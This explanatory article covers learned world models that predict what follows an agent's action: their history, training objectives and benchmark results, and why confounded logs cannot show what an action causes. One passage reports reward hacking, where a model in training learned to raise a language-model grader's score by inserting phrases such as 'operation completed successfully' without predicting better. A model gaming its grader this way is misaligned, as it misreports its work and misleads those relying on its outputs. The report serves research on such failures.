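# Learned world models that predict the consequences of actions, and what logged data can and cannot show about cause

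## What is a learned world model, and what is it for?

A learned world model is a computer model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's action. Given a description of the present situation and a possible action, it predicts what comes next, usually as a range of possible results with a probability for each. It is "learned" from data, mostly records of past situations, actions and results, rather than built from rules written by an engineer. An agent can use the model to compare several actions before taking any of them, which matters most where trying things out is slow or risky. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives three examples: robots, which run at the speed of their hardware; machine learning engineering, where a single action can mean days of training; and software agents with access to a live user account, where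 a mistake can move someone's money.

### The basic terms, on one case

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. One example is enough to define the terms. A software agent looks after an online shop's payment service, which has begun to return errors. The agent can restart the service, wait, or call an engineer.

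The *state* (s) is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, including free memory, the queue of waiting requests, the condition of the database behind the service and any bug in the latest release. The *observation* (o) is the part of the state that the agent sees at a given moment, such as the error rate and the last lines of the log file. The *action* (a) is the restart, the wait or the call. The *outcome* is the next state (s′), or as much of it as the agent can observe, including what the shop's owner cares about, such as whether customers can pay. The *reward*, if the designer defines one, is a number for how good the outcome is.

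One observation rarely reveals the state, so the agent uses the *history* (h), which is everything observed and done so far. For example, a high memory reading could come from a busy afternoon or a memory leak, and the agent needs the past hour's readings to tell which. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds that history can help even when the state can be observed directly, because past responses show how this particular environment behaves. For instance, the history might show that a service failed again ten minutes after its last restart.

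A *policy*, written π(a|h), is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, possibly with some randomness. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, human or machine, that produced the actions in the log. For the shop, it might combine the decisions of on-call engineers with an old script that restarts the service whenever errors pass a threshold.

The *transition model* is the core of a world model. It is a probability distribution over the next state given the current state and an action, p(s′|s,a). When part of the state is hidden, it is instead a distribution over the next observation given the history and an action, p(o′|h,a). If the action is restarting a service, for example, the model might put most of the probability on recovery, some on a second failure within the hour, and a little on the service never coming back up. When the model predicts observations, its predictions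 reflect uncertainty about both the service's current state and how a service in that state would respond. Using each prediction as input to the next produces a *rollout*, a predicted sequence of several steps.

### How a world model differs from a policy

A policy settles what to do, and a world model predicts what will happen. Both can come from the same log. To learn a policy by imitation, an algorithm takes the history as input and the recorded action as the target. To learn a world model, it takes the history and the action as input and the next observation as the target. The chain rule of probability ties the two together:

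p(a, o′ | h) = π(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

Here π, the behaviour policy, describes how the engineers and the script chose actions, and p(o′|h,a) describes how the service behaved after each action. Some recent systems, which Zhu calls world-action models, learn both jointly.

The difference matters in practice when the goal changes. Suppose the owner decides that losing an order is worse than ten more minutes of downtime. The best action may change, but the likely results of a restart do not. An agent with a world model can therefore keep its predictions and rate the predicted results differently, while an agent that only imitates the engineers has to learn again from new examples. According to Zhu, imitation also lacks any explicit means of doing better than the people being copied.

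To decide what to do, a system must also rate the outcomes its world model predicts and search through the possible actions. A world model can exist without either of these. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, gives the example of a weather emulator that simulates many steps ahead but has no planner.

### Uses

The simplest use of a world model is to choose among actions. The agent uses the model to predict the outcomes of restarting, waiting and calling an engineer, rates each outcome, and takes the action with the best predicted outcome.

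Some tasks need several steps in the right order, such as moving traffic to a spare copy of the service, restarting the faulty one, and moving the traffic back. To plan them, the agent computes a rollout for each candidate sequence of actions and compares the predicted outcomes. Prediction errors build up with each step, so agents typically carry out only the first action of the best plan, observe the result, and plan again. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

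A world model can also stand in for the environment while a policy is learning. The policy picks an action, the model returns a predicted result, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy, without touching the live service. In a position paper, Yang argues that this should be the normal arrangement for expensive or risky tasks. Real actions would serve mainly to gather data and to validate, and their results would go back into both the world model and the agent.

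A world model can also help check an action for harm. Another system, such as a language model, may propose the action, while the world model only predicts its consequences. A *predictive guardrail* uses this prediction to warn about, revise or block the action before it runs. If the shop's agent proposes to restart the database too, and the model predicts the loss of all open orders, the guardrail can hold the command until a person has reviewed it.

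A model that is good enough for one of these purposes may fail at another. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that planning needs predictions that respond correctly to changes in action and stay accurate over many steps. Training a policy inside the model is harder still, because the policy changes as it learns and moves into situations that are rare in the log. They conclude that a single score for world models, regardless of use, is hard to defend.

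### History of the idea

Control engineers have long estimated models of machines from recorded inputs and outputs, a practice called system identification. Around 1990, several researchers combined it with neural networks that learn to act. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, used two networks: a controller that chose the actions, and a model that received the controller's inputs and outputs and learned to predict the controller's next inputs. These inputs included "pain" signals that the controller was supposed to keep at zero. To improve the controller, the algorithm treated the model as if it were the environment and calculated how the total predicted pain would change with each of the controller's weights.

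Schmidhuber also pointed out that if both networks learn at the same time, the controller can get stuck repeating one poor action, and the model then gets no data on what the alternatives would do. A log also lacks this data if its behaviour policy always responded to a problem in the same way.

The phrase "world model" was also in use in 1990. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) linked copies of a learned model into a chain and improved a whole plan by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments in the direction that raises the predicted reward). They tested this on a robotics task and on balancing a pole. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, which alternates between trial and error in the world and planning with a learned model of it. His 1991 paper *Dyna, an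 Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* already allowed for planning with "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect world models".

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) brought the term wide attention. One network in their agent compressed each video frame of a car-racing game to 32 numbers. Another predicted the next compressed frame from the current one, the action and a running memory. A controller with only 867 adjustable weights turned the compressed frame and the memory into steering, acceleration and braking. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, where 900 counts as solving the game, and a version without the predictive network's memory averaged 632. The controller did not plan in this test, and used the memory only as an extra input. In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely on the model's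 own predictions and then transferred it to the actual game.

Two systems from 2019 took planning and simulated training much further. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) presented MuZero, which searches ahead in a learned model whose internal states need not resemble a board or a screen. It set a new best result on a suite of Atari video games and played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented Dreamer, which learns its policy from predicted trajectories in a compressed state space. Across 20 control tasks with image input, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million environment steps, while the best competing method without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million.

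Ha and Schmidhuber collected their data from an agent that acted at random, and Dreamer collected its own by running its current policy with random noise added. An operations log differs because the engineers who chose the actions may have known things that the log doesn't include.

Between 2024 and 2026 the idea spread to language, video and abstract features. Chu and colleagues describe systems that use text to simulate web pages and social situations, and Yang describes models that predict the result of running a program without running it. Genie, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, learned from videos without action labels. It inferred a set of actions from the footage that can be used to control the generated video, although Zhu notes that mapping such actions to commands a real machine can execute is still a challenge. Models in the JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture)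 family predict a compact representation of the next observation rather than its pixels. V-JEPA learns to do this from video without action labels, while LeWorldModel (2026) also uses the action.

### One term for several objects

As a result the term has no agreed meaning. Yu and colleagues count six partly overlapping things that researchers now call a world model:

| Object | What it does |
|---|---|
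| Action-conditioned environment model | Predicts the next state, and often the reward, for a given action |
| Latent imagination model | Does the same over many steps in a compressed internal state |
| Future-video predictor | Generates plausible future frames from images, text, video or actions |
| Interactive neural simulator | Generates observations step by step in response to actions, as a substitute environment |
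| Latent predictive representation | Predicts abstract features of the future instead of pixels |
| Synthetic-data engine or executable planner | Generates trajectories, demonstrations or plans for robots to learn from or carry out |

Other surveys report the same disagreement. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), on robotic manipulation, contrasts two definitions. The one from the chip maker NVIDIA centres on generating videos with the right spatial and physical properties, while Hafner and co-workers treat prediction conditioned on actions as a core feature. *World Models* (2026), a survey of architectures and applications (not Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper), proposes the name "predictive world models" for those that forecast the results of actions and support decisions, and "generative world simulators" for those that produce realistic sensory data without necessarily allowing control.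 Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the term in another sense. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) uses it for a representation within a network, and leaves a joint model of states, actions and their results as an extension.

For an agent that has to choose, what counts is whether the action is one of the inputs. A predictor without it averages over whatever the behaviour policy tended to do:

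p(o′ | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · p(o′ | h, a)

If the shop's engineers restart the service after nearly every alarm, and restarts usually work, such a predictor will forecast recovery after an alarm. The forecast will usually be right, but it won't help the engineers decide whether to restart or wait. From here on, "world model" means the action-conditioned kind, whether it predicts numbers, text, video or compressed features.

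### Three questions about an action

Even with the action among the inputs, a prediction can mean more than one thing.

*Observational prediction*, p(s′|s,a), describes what usually came next in the recorded cases where the service was in state s and somebody restarted it. A model fitted to a log estimates this quantity.

*Interventional prediction*, written p(s′|s,do(a)), is a prediction of what follows if the agent takes action a in state s. This is the prediction the agent needs when it decides whether to restart. The notation do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside, regardless of the circumstances that would normally have led to it, whereas a on its own means only that the action occurred, for whatever reason.

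The two predictions can differ because of a *confounder*, a factor that influences both which action someone took and what happened next. For example, an engineer who has heard that the database is down may leave the payment service alone, and the service will keep failing because of the database fault. A model that has no information about the database may wrongly attribute the continued failure to the engineer's inaction.

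Yu and colleagues also treat interventional prediction as what matters for decision-making, but they contrast it with a forecast that leaves out the coming actions. The difference between interventional prediction and p(s′|s,a) is easier to miss, since both include the action and a program for either may take the same inputs and return the same type of output.

The question "What would have happened instead?" is *counterfactual*, and it concerns one particular past episode. Last Tuesday an engineer restarted the service and several orders vanished. Would they have survived if she had waited? Answering this means holding fixed the particular circumstances of that Tuesday, including any that nobody recorded, and changing only the action, so knowing how restarts turn out in general is not enough. Usage in the literature is looser. Chu and colleagues apply "counterfactual" to any change of action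 in a simulated future, and Yu and colleagues warn that several of the titles they cite use the word for interventional predictions.

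## How is a transition model fitted from logged records?

Training adjusts a transition model's weights until the model gives high probability to the logged outcomes. Designs differ mainly in the form of the prediction, which may be a compressed internal state, a set of abstract features, or text.

### What one record holds

A log is a sequence of observations and actions. An engineer cuts it into records with three parts: the history before an action, the action itself, and the next observation. In the shop's log, one record might hold the past hour of memory readings and error messages, a restart at 14:05, and the condition of the service at 14:15. An episode with ten actions gives ten records, one for each action.

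A transition model can use only what its records include. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print, without running it. Each record's input is the program, the installed software packages with their versions, a summary of the data, and the time limit. The target is the type of error (if any), the printed output, the program's validation score, and whether it wrote a results file. Without the list of packages, the model could not tell a program that will run from one that will crash because a library is missing.

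Part of the state usually stays out of the record, and the history has to stand in for it. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica*, describe the environment's response in two steps: the action changes the hidden state, and the new state produces an observation. Write P(o′|s,a) for the two steps together. A model that has only the history then learns an average over the hidden states:

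p(o′ | h, a) = Σₛ p(s | h, a) · P(o′ | s, a)

The weight p(s|h,a) is the fraction of logged cases with this history and action in which the hidden state was s. If memory use has climbed steadily for an hour, a memory leak gets most of the weight, and the prediction is close to how a leaking service would respond. If the history fits several states equally well, the prediction averages their outcomes.

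A longer history helps, but it can't always hold enough. In a company workspace with millions of files, an example from Li, Inan and colleagues, a fixed summary may leave out the one entry that determines the result. Their system therefore has the model make read-only queries before it predicts. A customer record might point to an account, the account to a policy, and the policy to the relevant exception. They prove that if the needed fact lies at the end of D such lookups, with K possible next items each time, D + 1 queries are enough when each can depend on the last. A method that chooses all its queries in advance needs a number that grows as K to the power D. With three lookups and ten options each, the first method needs four queries and the second needs about a thousand.

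### The likelihood objective

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights θ that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. In practice the training program minimises an average over the N records:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

When part of the state is hidden, h replaces s and o′ replaces s′. The loss on a record is zero if the model assigned the actual outcome a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

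In one record from the shop, an engineer restarted the service, and it failed again within the hour. Before this training step, the model assigned a probability of 70% to recovery, 25% to a second failure, and 5% to the service never coming back. The loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. It would have been 0.36 if the service had recovered and 3.00 if it had never come back.

The training program then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In a simplified case, the only weights are the three scores that the model converts into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability of that outcome, minus one if the outcome occurred. The slopes here are 0.70 for recovery, −0.75 for a second failure and 0.05 for no return. After a step of size 0.1 in the opposite direction,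 the probabilities are about 67%, 28% and 5%, and the loss on this record falls to 1.28.

Each record shifts the model only slightly, so the result depends on the whole log. Suppose the log has 100 restarts after the same history, of which 60 led to recovery, 30 to a second failure and 10 to no return. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.90, when the model predicts 60%, 30% and 10%. The original prediction of 70%, 25% and 5% gives about 0.93. In real logs hardly any history occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, and this works only if the log has good coverage.

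The same objective covers other kinds of outcome. If the outcome is a number and the model predicts a bell curve of fixed width around its best estimate, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the squared error. If the outcome is text, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments), so the loss is a sum over tokens.

### Latent dynamics models

A camera image has thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant to the decision. A latent dynamics model compresses each observation into a short internal code and predicts the next code. Dreamer, whose 2019 version appeared above, works this way. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3. In the formulas below, m is the network's memory, z the code and o the observation:

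- The sequence model updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action: mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The encoder turns the memory and the actual observation into a code: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | mₜ, oₜ).
- The dynamics predictor has to predict that code from the memory alone, without the observation: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | mₜ).
- Three further parts use the memory and the code to predict the reward rₜ, to predict whether the episode continues (cₜ), and to reconstruct the observation.

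Training minimises the sum of three terms, L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep. The prediction term is the likelihood objective applied to the observation, the reward and the continuation signal:

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | mₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | mₜ, zₜ)

The other two losses, L_dyn and L_rep, both measure the gap between the encoder's distribution q and the predictor's distribution p using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the extra average loss from predicting with p when outcomes follow q. For L_dyn, training holds the encoder's code fixed and moves the prediction towards it. For L_rep, which has a smaller weight of 0.1, training holds the prediction fixed and moves the code towards it, which makes the codes easier to predict.

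Taken too far, this would make the model useless, because the encoder could give every observation the same code, which would be perfectly predictable but contain no information. DreamerV3 therefore ignores both terms once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), and the need to reconstruct observations keeps useful detail in the code.

To compute a rollout, the model uses the predicted code in place of the encoder's and feeds it back into the sequence model with the next candidate action. In one demonstration, DreamerV3 predicted 45 frames of a maze from five real frames and the full sequence of actions. The reward part predicts the reward at each step, so an agent can compare rollouts without generating images.

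DreamerV3 gathers its records while it acts. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) fitted DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, entirely to a fixed set of recordings of the video game Minecraft. A tokenizer compresses the video frames, and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) predicts the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. Only a small part of the video needed action labels. Dreamer 4 then practised inside this model and became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

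Dreamer 4's network also receives the player's current task, which it uses to choose actions and predict rewards. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap blocked this information from reaching the part that predicts the next frame. Otherwise the network could have learned to predict, for example, that a player whose task is to collect wood will soon have wood, whichever keys the player presses.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

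Joint-embedding models drop the reconstruction altogether. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) lists three components: an encoder E for the state, an encoder A for the action, and a predictor g. Training minimises the distance between the predicted features of the next observation and its actual features:

L = distance( g(E(o), A(a)), E(o′) )

Details that the encoder leaves out, such as the movement of leaves in the background, don't increase the loss. But without a decoder, the encoder can bring this loss to zero by giving every observation the same features, a failure called collapse. One remedy is to penalize features that vary too little or duplicate one another. Another is to compute the target features with a slowly updated average of the encoder's past weights.

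*V-JEPA 2* (2025) trains in two stages, which prevents the predictor from lowering its loss by making the target features uninformative. The encoder first learns from video alone and then stays frozen, so the target features no longer change. The predictor then learns from recordings of a robot arm under human remote control, with the arm's position and the control commands as additional inputs. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the encoder used more than a million hours of internet video, while the predictor needed only 62 hours of robot data. Planning in feature space took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generates pixels. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the two stages and trains larger predictors on data from many types of robot.

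A model trained with the feature-prediction loss usually makes a single prediction rather than predicting a distribution. *VJEPA* (2026) notes this limitation and proposes a probabilistic version (the "V" stands for "variational", not "video"). The limitation matters when the same action can have very different outcomes. If a service recovers after six restarts out of ten and fails after the other four, the prediction with the lowest squared error lies between the features of a working service and those of a failed one, and may match neither.

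### Language models that write the next observation

A software agent's observations are often text, such as command output, a web page or an error message. A language model can then serve as the transition model, taking the history and action as its prompt and generating the next observation. Zhu points out that ordinary next-token training on whole transcripts teaches a model to predict actions as well as observations. To fit only a world model, the training program computes the loss only on the observation tokens.

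In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in five text environments. In four of them, the language model GPT-4o was the behaviour policy, and they kept both its successes and failures. For the fifth, StableToolBench, they used a public dataset. They then fine-tuned two small open models and measured how often these predicted both the next state and the task-success signal exactly.

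They also ran a test over whole episodes. An agent attempted a task inside the world model, and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio divides the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. These are the results for the model based on Qwen2.5-7B, with the ratio computed from averages over seven agents:

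| Environment | Training data | Exact match | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 40,000 trajectories | 99.87% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 40,000 trajectories | 98.60% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 40,000 trajectories | 70.60% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 70,000 trajectories | 79.05% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 160,000 single calls | 48.90% | not applicable |

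Fine-tuning improved accuracy substantially. The best of seven commercial models, given three examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, reached 77% on ALFWorld. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 trajectories in the first three environments but was still rising at 160,000 samples on StableToolBench.

The two measures can rank environments differently. TextWorld has a lower exact-match score than WebShop but a much higher consistency ratio, because exact match marks a correct state as wrong if it is worded differently. In WebShop, the agents succeeded in 30% of real tasks on average, but in only 20% when they replayed actions chosen inside the model. The main difficulty was search results, which depend on a product catalogue that the model can't see. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the rollouts from real search results, the consistency ratio for the GPT-4o agent rose from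 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ALFWorld score was also high partly because the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The model received the same kind of description in SciWorld, but operations logs rarely include one. The 99.87% score therefore shows that a language model can learn the rules of a small, orderly environment when it has the relevant facts, but provides little evidence about environments where those facts are missing.

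The range of behaviour in the log mattered too. A SciWorld model fitted only to GPT-4o's trajectories had a consistency ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which takes actions that GPT-4o seldom takes. Fitting the model to the same amount of data from four agents raised the ratio to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team applied the approach at a much larger scale. The team collected more than 10 million trajectories in seven domains, including command lines, web search, software engineering and Android phones. Most came from agents working on machines the team had set up for this purpose, and the rest came from public recordings and the team's earlier model training. The team first trained one large model on the trajectories and on specialist texts in subjects such as law and medicine, then on examples with written reasoning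 before each prediction, and finally with reinforcement learning.

The Qwen team scored predictions on 2,170 test cases from real environments, using another language model to compare each prediction with the actual observation. The larger of its two models averaged 58.71 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.4, the best of the other models, at 58.25. Comparing the team's models before and after world-model training is more informative. The larger model's average rose from 54.74 to 58.71, and the smaller model's rose from 47.73 to 56.39. Web search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82, for much the same reason as in WebShop.

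### Training by reinforcement learning

Likelihood training on text rewards the exact wording. If the log reads "You see a mug and a pepper shaker" and the model writes "There is a pepper shaker and a mug", the loss is high even though the content is the same. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) proposes a method, RWML, that rewards similar meaning instead. The model writes out some reasoning and then a predicted next state. A separate, ready-made network converts the predicted and the actual state into lists of numbers (embeddings), and the reward depends on the distance d between them:

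reward = 1 if d(predicted, actual) < τ, and 0 otherwise

For each record, the model generates several predictions, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The records come from the model's own attempts at tasks, so the method needs no expert demonstrations. The method drops most of the records that a simpler model already predicts reliably.

RWML trains the same language model that will later act. This training raised the model's success rate from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld and from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A control run that rewarded only the correct format reached 15.1% and 32.2%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict. Adding training on task success raised the rates to 87.9% and 43.7%, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for training on task success alone.

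Likelihood training on the same records lowered the success rate on ALFWorld to 2.8%. It appears to have damaged the model's abilities other than prediction. After likelihood training on ALFWorld data, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 10 points, compared with about 2 after RWML. This is compatible with the near-perfect predictions that Li, Wang and colleagues got in the same environment, because their model only had to predict, while a different model acted.

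A model can also learn to game its reward. When the Qwen team used a language model to grade predictions, the model in training learned to raise its grade, without predicting more accurately, by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". In response, the team checked some predictions with ordinary program code and required exact matches wherever the correct output was fixed. In the RWML experiments, replacing the embedding distance with a language model's graded score cut success on ALFWorld to 3.6%.

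Reinforcement learning also changes what the model predicts when the outcome is uncertain. In the earlier example, 100 restarts led to 60 recoveries, 30 second failures and 10 cases of no return. A model fitted by likelihood and sampled repeatedly will predict recovery about 60% of the time, and its average reward under a rule like RWML's would be 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A model that always predicts recovery would average 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the model towards the most common outcome, although RWML includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This is a drawback for a predictive guardrail, because the outcome it has to catch is often rare.

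### Failed runs in the log

Failed runs are as useful as successful ones for fitting a world model, because the agent needs to know which actions lead to failure. People who keep records for training often prefer successful runs, which make good examples for imitation. Ko and colleagues instead kept every type of run in their log of 497,056 programs written by five language models, of which 52.3% crashed and another 7.0% ran out of time. They argue that a model fitted only to clean runs would be least accurate on faulty programs, where an agent most needs a warning. Such a model would have no crashes to learn from and could come to predict success for almost any program.

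Ko and colleagues tested MLE-World on 1,700 new programs. Another language model judged that its predicted output matched the real output in 77.9% of cases. They also prompted much larger models without fine-tuning them, and the best of these reached 41.1%. MLE-World caught every syntax error, since these are visible in the code, and did worst on timeouts, which depend on how long a program takes to run. All the new programs came from the 17 tasks in the training data. On three other tasks, MLE-World's match rate fell to 53.3%, and the best prompted model reached 42.1%.

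The Qwen team filtered its data more heavily. For phones, browsers and desktops, it removed trajectories with HTTP errors or other environment failures, as well as steps where the screen didn't change after an action. The team reasoned that these steps, often caused by a slow connection, teach the model to copy the previous screen. But slow connections and failed page loads also happen in real use, and a model fitted to the filtered records may underestimate their probability.

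### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

A transition model may predict a 50% chance of recovery because restarts work half the time, or because the log has too few similar cases to support a better estimate. The second kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, and more data would reduce it. A common way to measure it is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of the model, each with different random starting weights and often a different random sample of the log. Training on many similar cases brings the copies' predictions close together, but when there are few, the predictions tend to differ.

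To put a number on this, average the predictions p₁, …, p_M of the M copies into p̄, and let H be the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Then:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The average entropy of the individual copies' predictions reflects how unpredictable the outcome is according to the copies, and the disagreement estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose all four copies in an ensemble predict a 50% chance that a restart will succeed. For switching to the spare server, which the shop's engineers have tried only twice, two copies predict 95% and two predict 5%. The average is 50% in both cases, so the total entropy is the same, 0.69 nats. Disagreement accounts for none of this entropy for the restart but 0.49 nats of it for the spare server, so an agent would have good reason to treat the spare-server prediction with caution.

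A single model can't separate uncertainty caused by varying outcomes from uncertainty caused by missing data. MLE-World's confidence score is the probability it assigns to the most likely outcome, which is either a type of error or no error. Ko and colleagues found that its predictions were more accurate when the score was higher. But a low score could mean either that similar programs sometimes crash and sometimes don't, or that the log contains no similar programs.

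Comparing the models in an ensemble won't reveal a consistent bias in the log, because they all learn from that log and will make the same wrong predictions. More records of the same kind would only bring their predictions closer together.

### What the objective rewards

With many records, the average loss splits into two parts for each combination of history and action:

L(θ) = Σ d(h,a) · [ H(p_log) + KL(p_log ‖ p_θ) ]

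Here d(h,a) is the share of records with that history and action, and p_log is the distribution of outcomes that followed them in the log. The entropy of p_log doesn't depend on the model, so training can only reduce the KL term, which measures the mismatch between the model's predictions and the frequencies in the log. Feature distances and embedding rewards measure the match differently, but they also compare predictions with recorded outcomes.

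The loss weights errors by d(h,a), so it depends mostly on how well the model predicts the results of common actions. If the shop's engineers almost never waited during an outage, the model can be badly wrong about waiting and still have a very low loss.

For common actions, the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces p_log, the observational prediction. If 60% of restarts were followed by recovery, that model predicts 60%, regardless of how many of those recoveries would have happened without a restart.

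## When does what followed an action differ from what it caused?

What followed an action differs from what it caused when whoever chose the action based the choice on something that also affected the outcome but is missing from the model's data. In the log of the shop's payment service, the missing information could be how bad the fault looked to the engineer on call.

### The restart example

Suppose half of the service's faults are severe and half are minor. The engineers can tell them apart, perhaps from experience or a colleague's phone call, but nobody logs the severity. They restart the service in 80% of severe faults and 20% of minor ones, and otherwise wait. A restart helps with both kinds: it raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% for a minor fault, and from 20% to 50% for a severe one. Over 1,000 faults, the average results are:

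| | Restarts | Recoveries after a restart | Waits | Recoveries after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 minor faults | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| 500 severe faults | 400 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| All 1,000 faults | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 340 (68%) |

The log contains only the totals in the last row. A transition model fitted to it predicts recovery in 58% of cases after a restart and 68% after waiting, which accurately describes what happened. But the service would recover in 70% of cases if it were restarted after every fault (450 minor faults and 250 severe ones), and in only 50% if it were never restarted (400 and 100).

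An agent that relies on the fitted model will therefore always wait. The model predicts a recovery rate of 68%, but always waiting yields 50%, less than the 63% the engineers achieved.

Restarts look harmful in the log because the engineers used them mostly on the faults hardest to fix. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) describes the same problem in medical records, where a doctor chooses a treatment based partly on symptoms or intuitions that are not recorded. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) notes that a model could learn from hospital data that leaving the hospital makes a patient more likely to be healthy.

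### Where the gap comes from

Let u be the hidden factor, which here is severity. The fitted model learns the observational prediction:

p(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ p(u | s, a) · p(s′ | s, a, u)

The agent needs the interventional prediction:

p(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ p(u | s) · p(s′ | s, a, u)

The last factor is the same in both formulas, because a severe fault responds to a restart in the same way whoever ordered it. Only the weights differ. The observational prediction uses the share of severe faults among the cases in which the engineers took action a. The interventional prediction uses the share among all cases in state s, because setting the action from outside can't change how severe the fault already was.

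Bayes' rule connects the two weights through the behaviour policy π:

p(u | s, a) = p(u | s) · π(a | s, u) / π(a | s)

For a restart, the ratio on the right is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for severe faults and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for minor ones. The fitted model in effect weights each fault by this ratio.

With only two kinds of fault, the error in the predicted recovery rate is the product of two differences. The first is the share of severe faults among cases with this action minus their share among all cases. The second is the action's recovery rate for severe faults minus its rate for minor ones. The error is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.12 for a restart and (0.2 − 0.5) × (0.2 − 0.8) = +0.18 for waiting.

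The error disappears if either factor is zero, which happens if the engineers ignored severity or if severity had no effect on recovery. A hidden variable that affects the outcome therefore biases the model only if it is also related to the engineers' choice of action. For example, a hardware defect may make one restart in ten fail, but if the engineers don't know about the defect or anything related to it, the model averages over it with the correct weights.

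In *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) derive a similar pair of formulas for moving objects with hidden masses and friction, although they intervene on the state rather than the action. They connect the difference between the two formulas to Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a trend, as in the restart table.

### Why more data does not help

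A larger log makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it. The 95% confidence interval for the apparent advantage of waiting is about 4 to 16 percentage points with 1,000 faults and about 9.8 to 10.2 with a million, but restarting is actually better by 20 points.

A larger model or a better training method doesn't help either. In a hypothetical second shop, all faults are alike, a restart works 58% of the time, waiting works 68% of the time, and the engineers choose between them by tossing a coin. Waiting really is better in this shop, but its log would have the same proportions as the first shop's, so an analyst couldn't tell from the two logs which shop was which.

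*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that different confounded environments can produce the same observational distribution but respond differently to interventions. Observational data alone then cannot identify the effect of an intervention, and choosing between the candidate environments takes further measurements, experiments or assumptions. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that most methods for learning a model and planning with it implicitly assume there are no hidden confounders. They call conventional model learning "fundamentally inconsistent" when such confounders exist.

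### Two conditions under which the log is enough

A model fitted to the log gives the interventional prediction if two conditions hold:

- **No unseen confounder.** Among cases with the same history h, the choice of action carries no information about how any of the possible actions would turn out. In symbols, s′(a) ⊥ A | h, where A is the action taken and s′(a) is the outcome that action a would produce.
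- **Coverage.** The behaviour policy sometimes took every action that the agent may consider, so π(a|h) > 0. With a finite log, it also has to have taken each one often enough for a reliable estimate.

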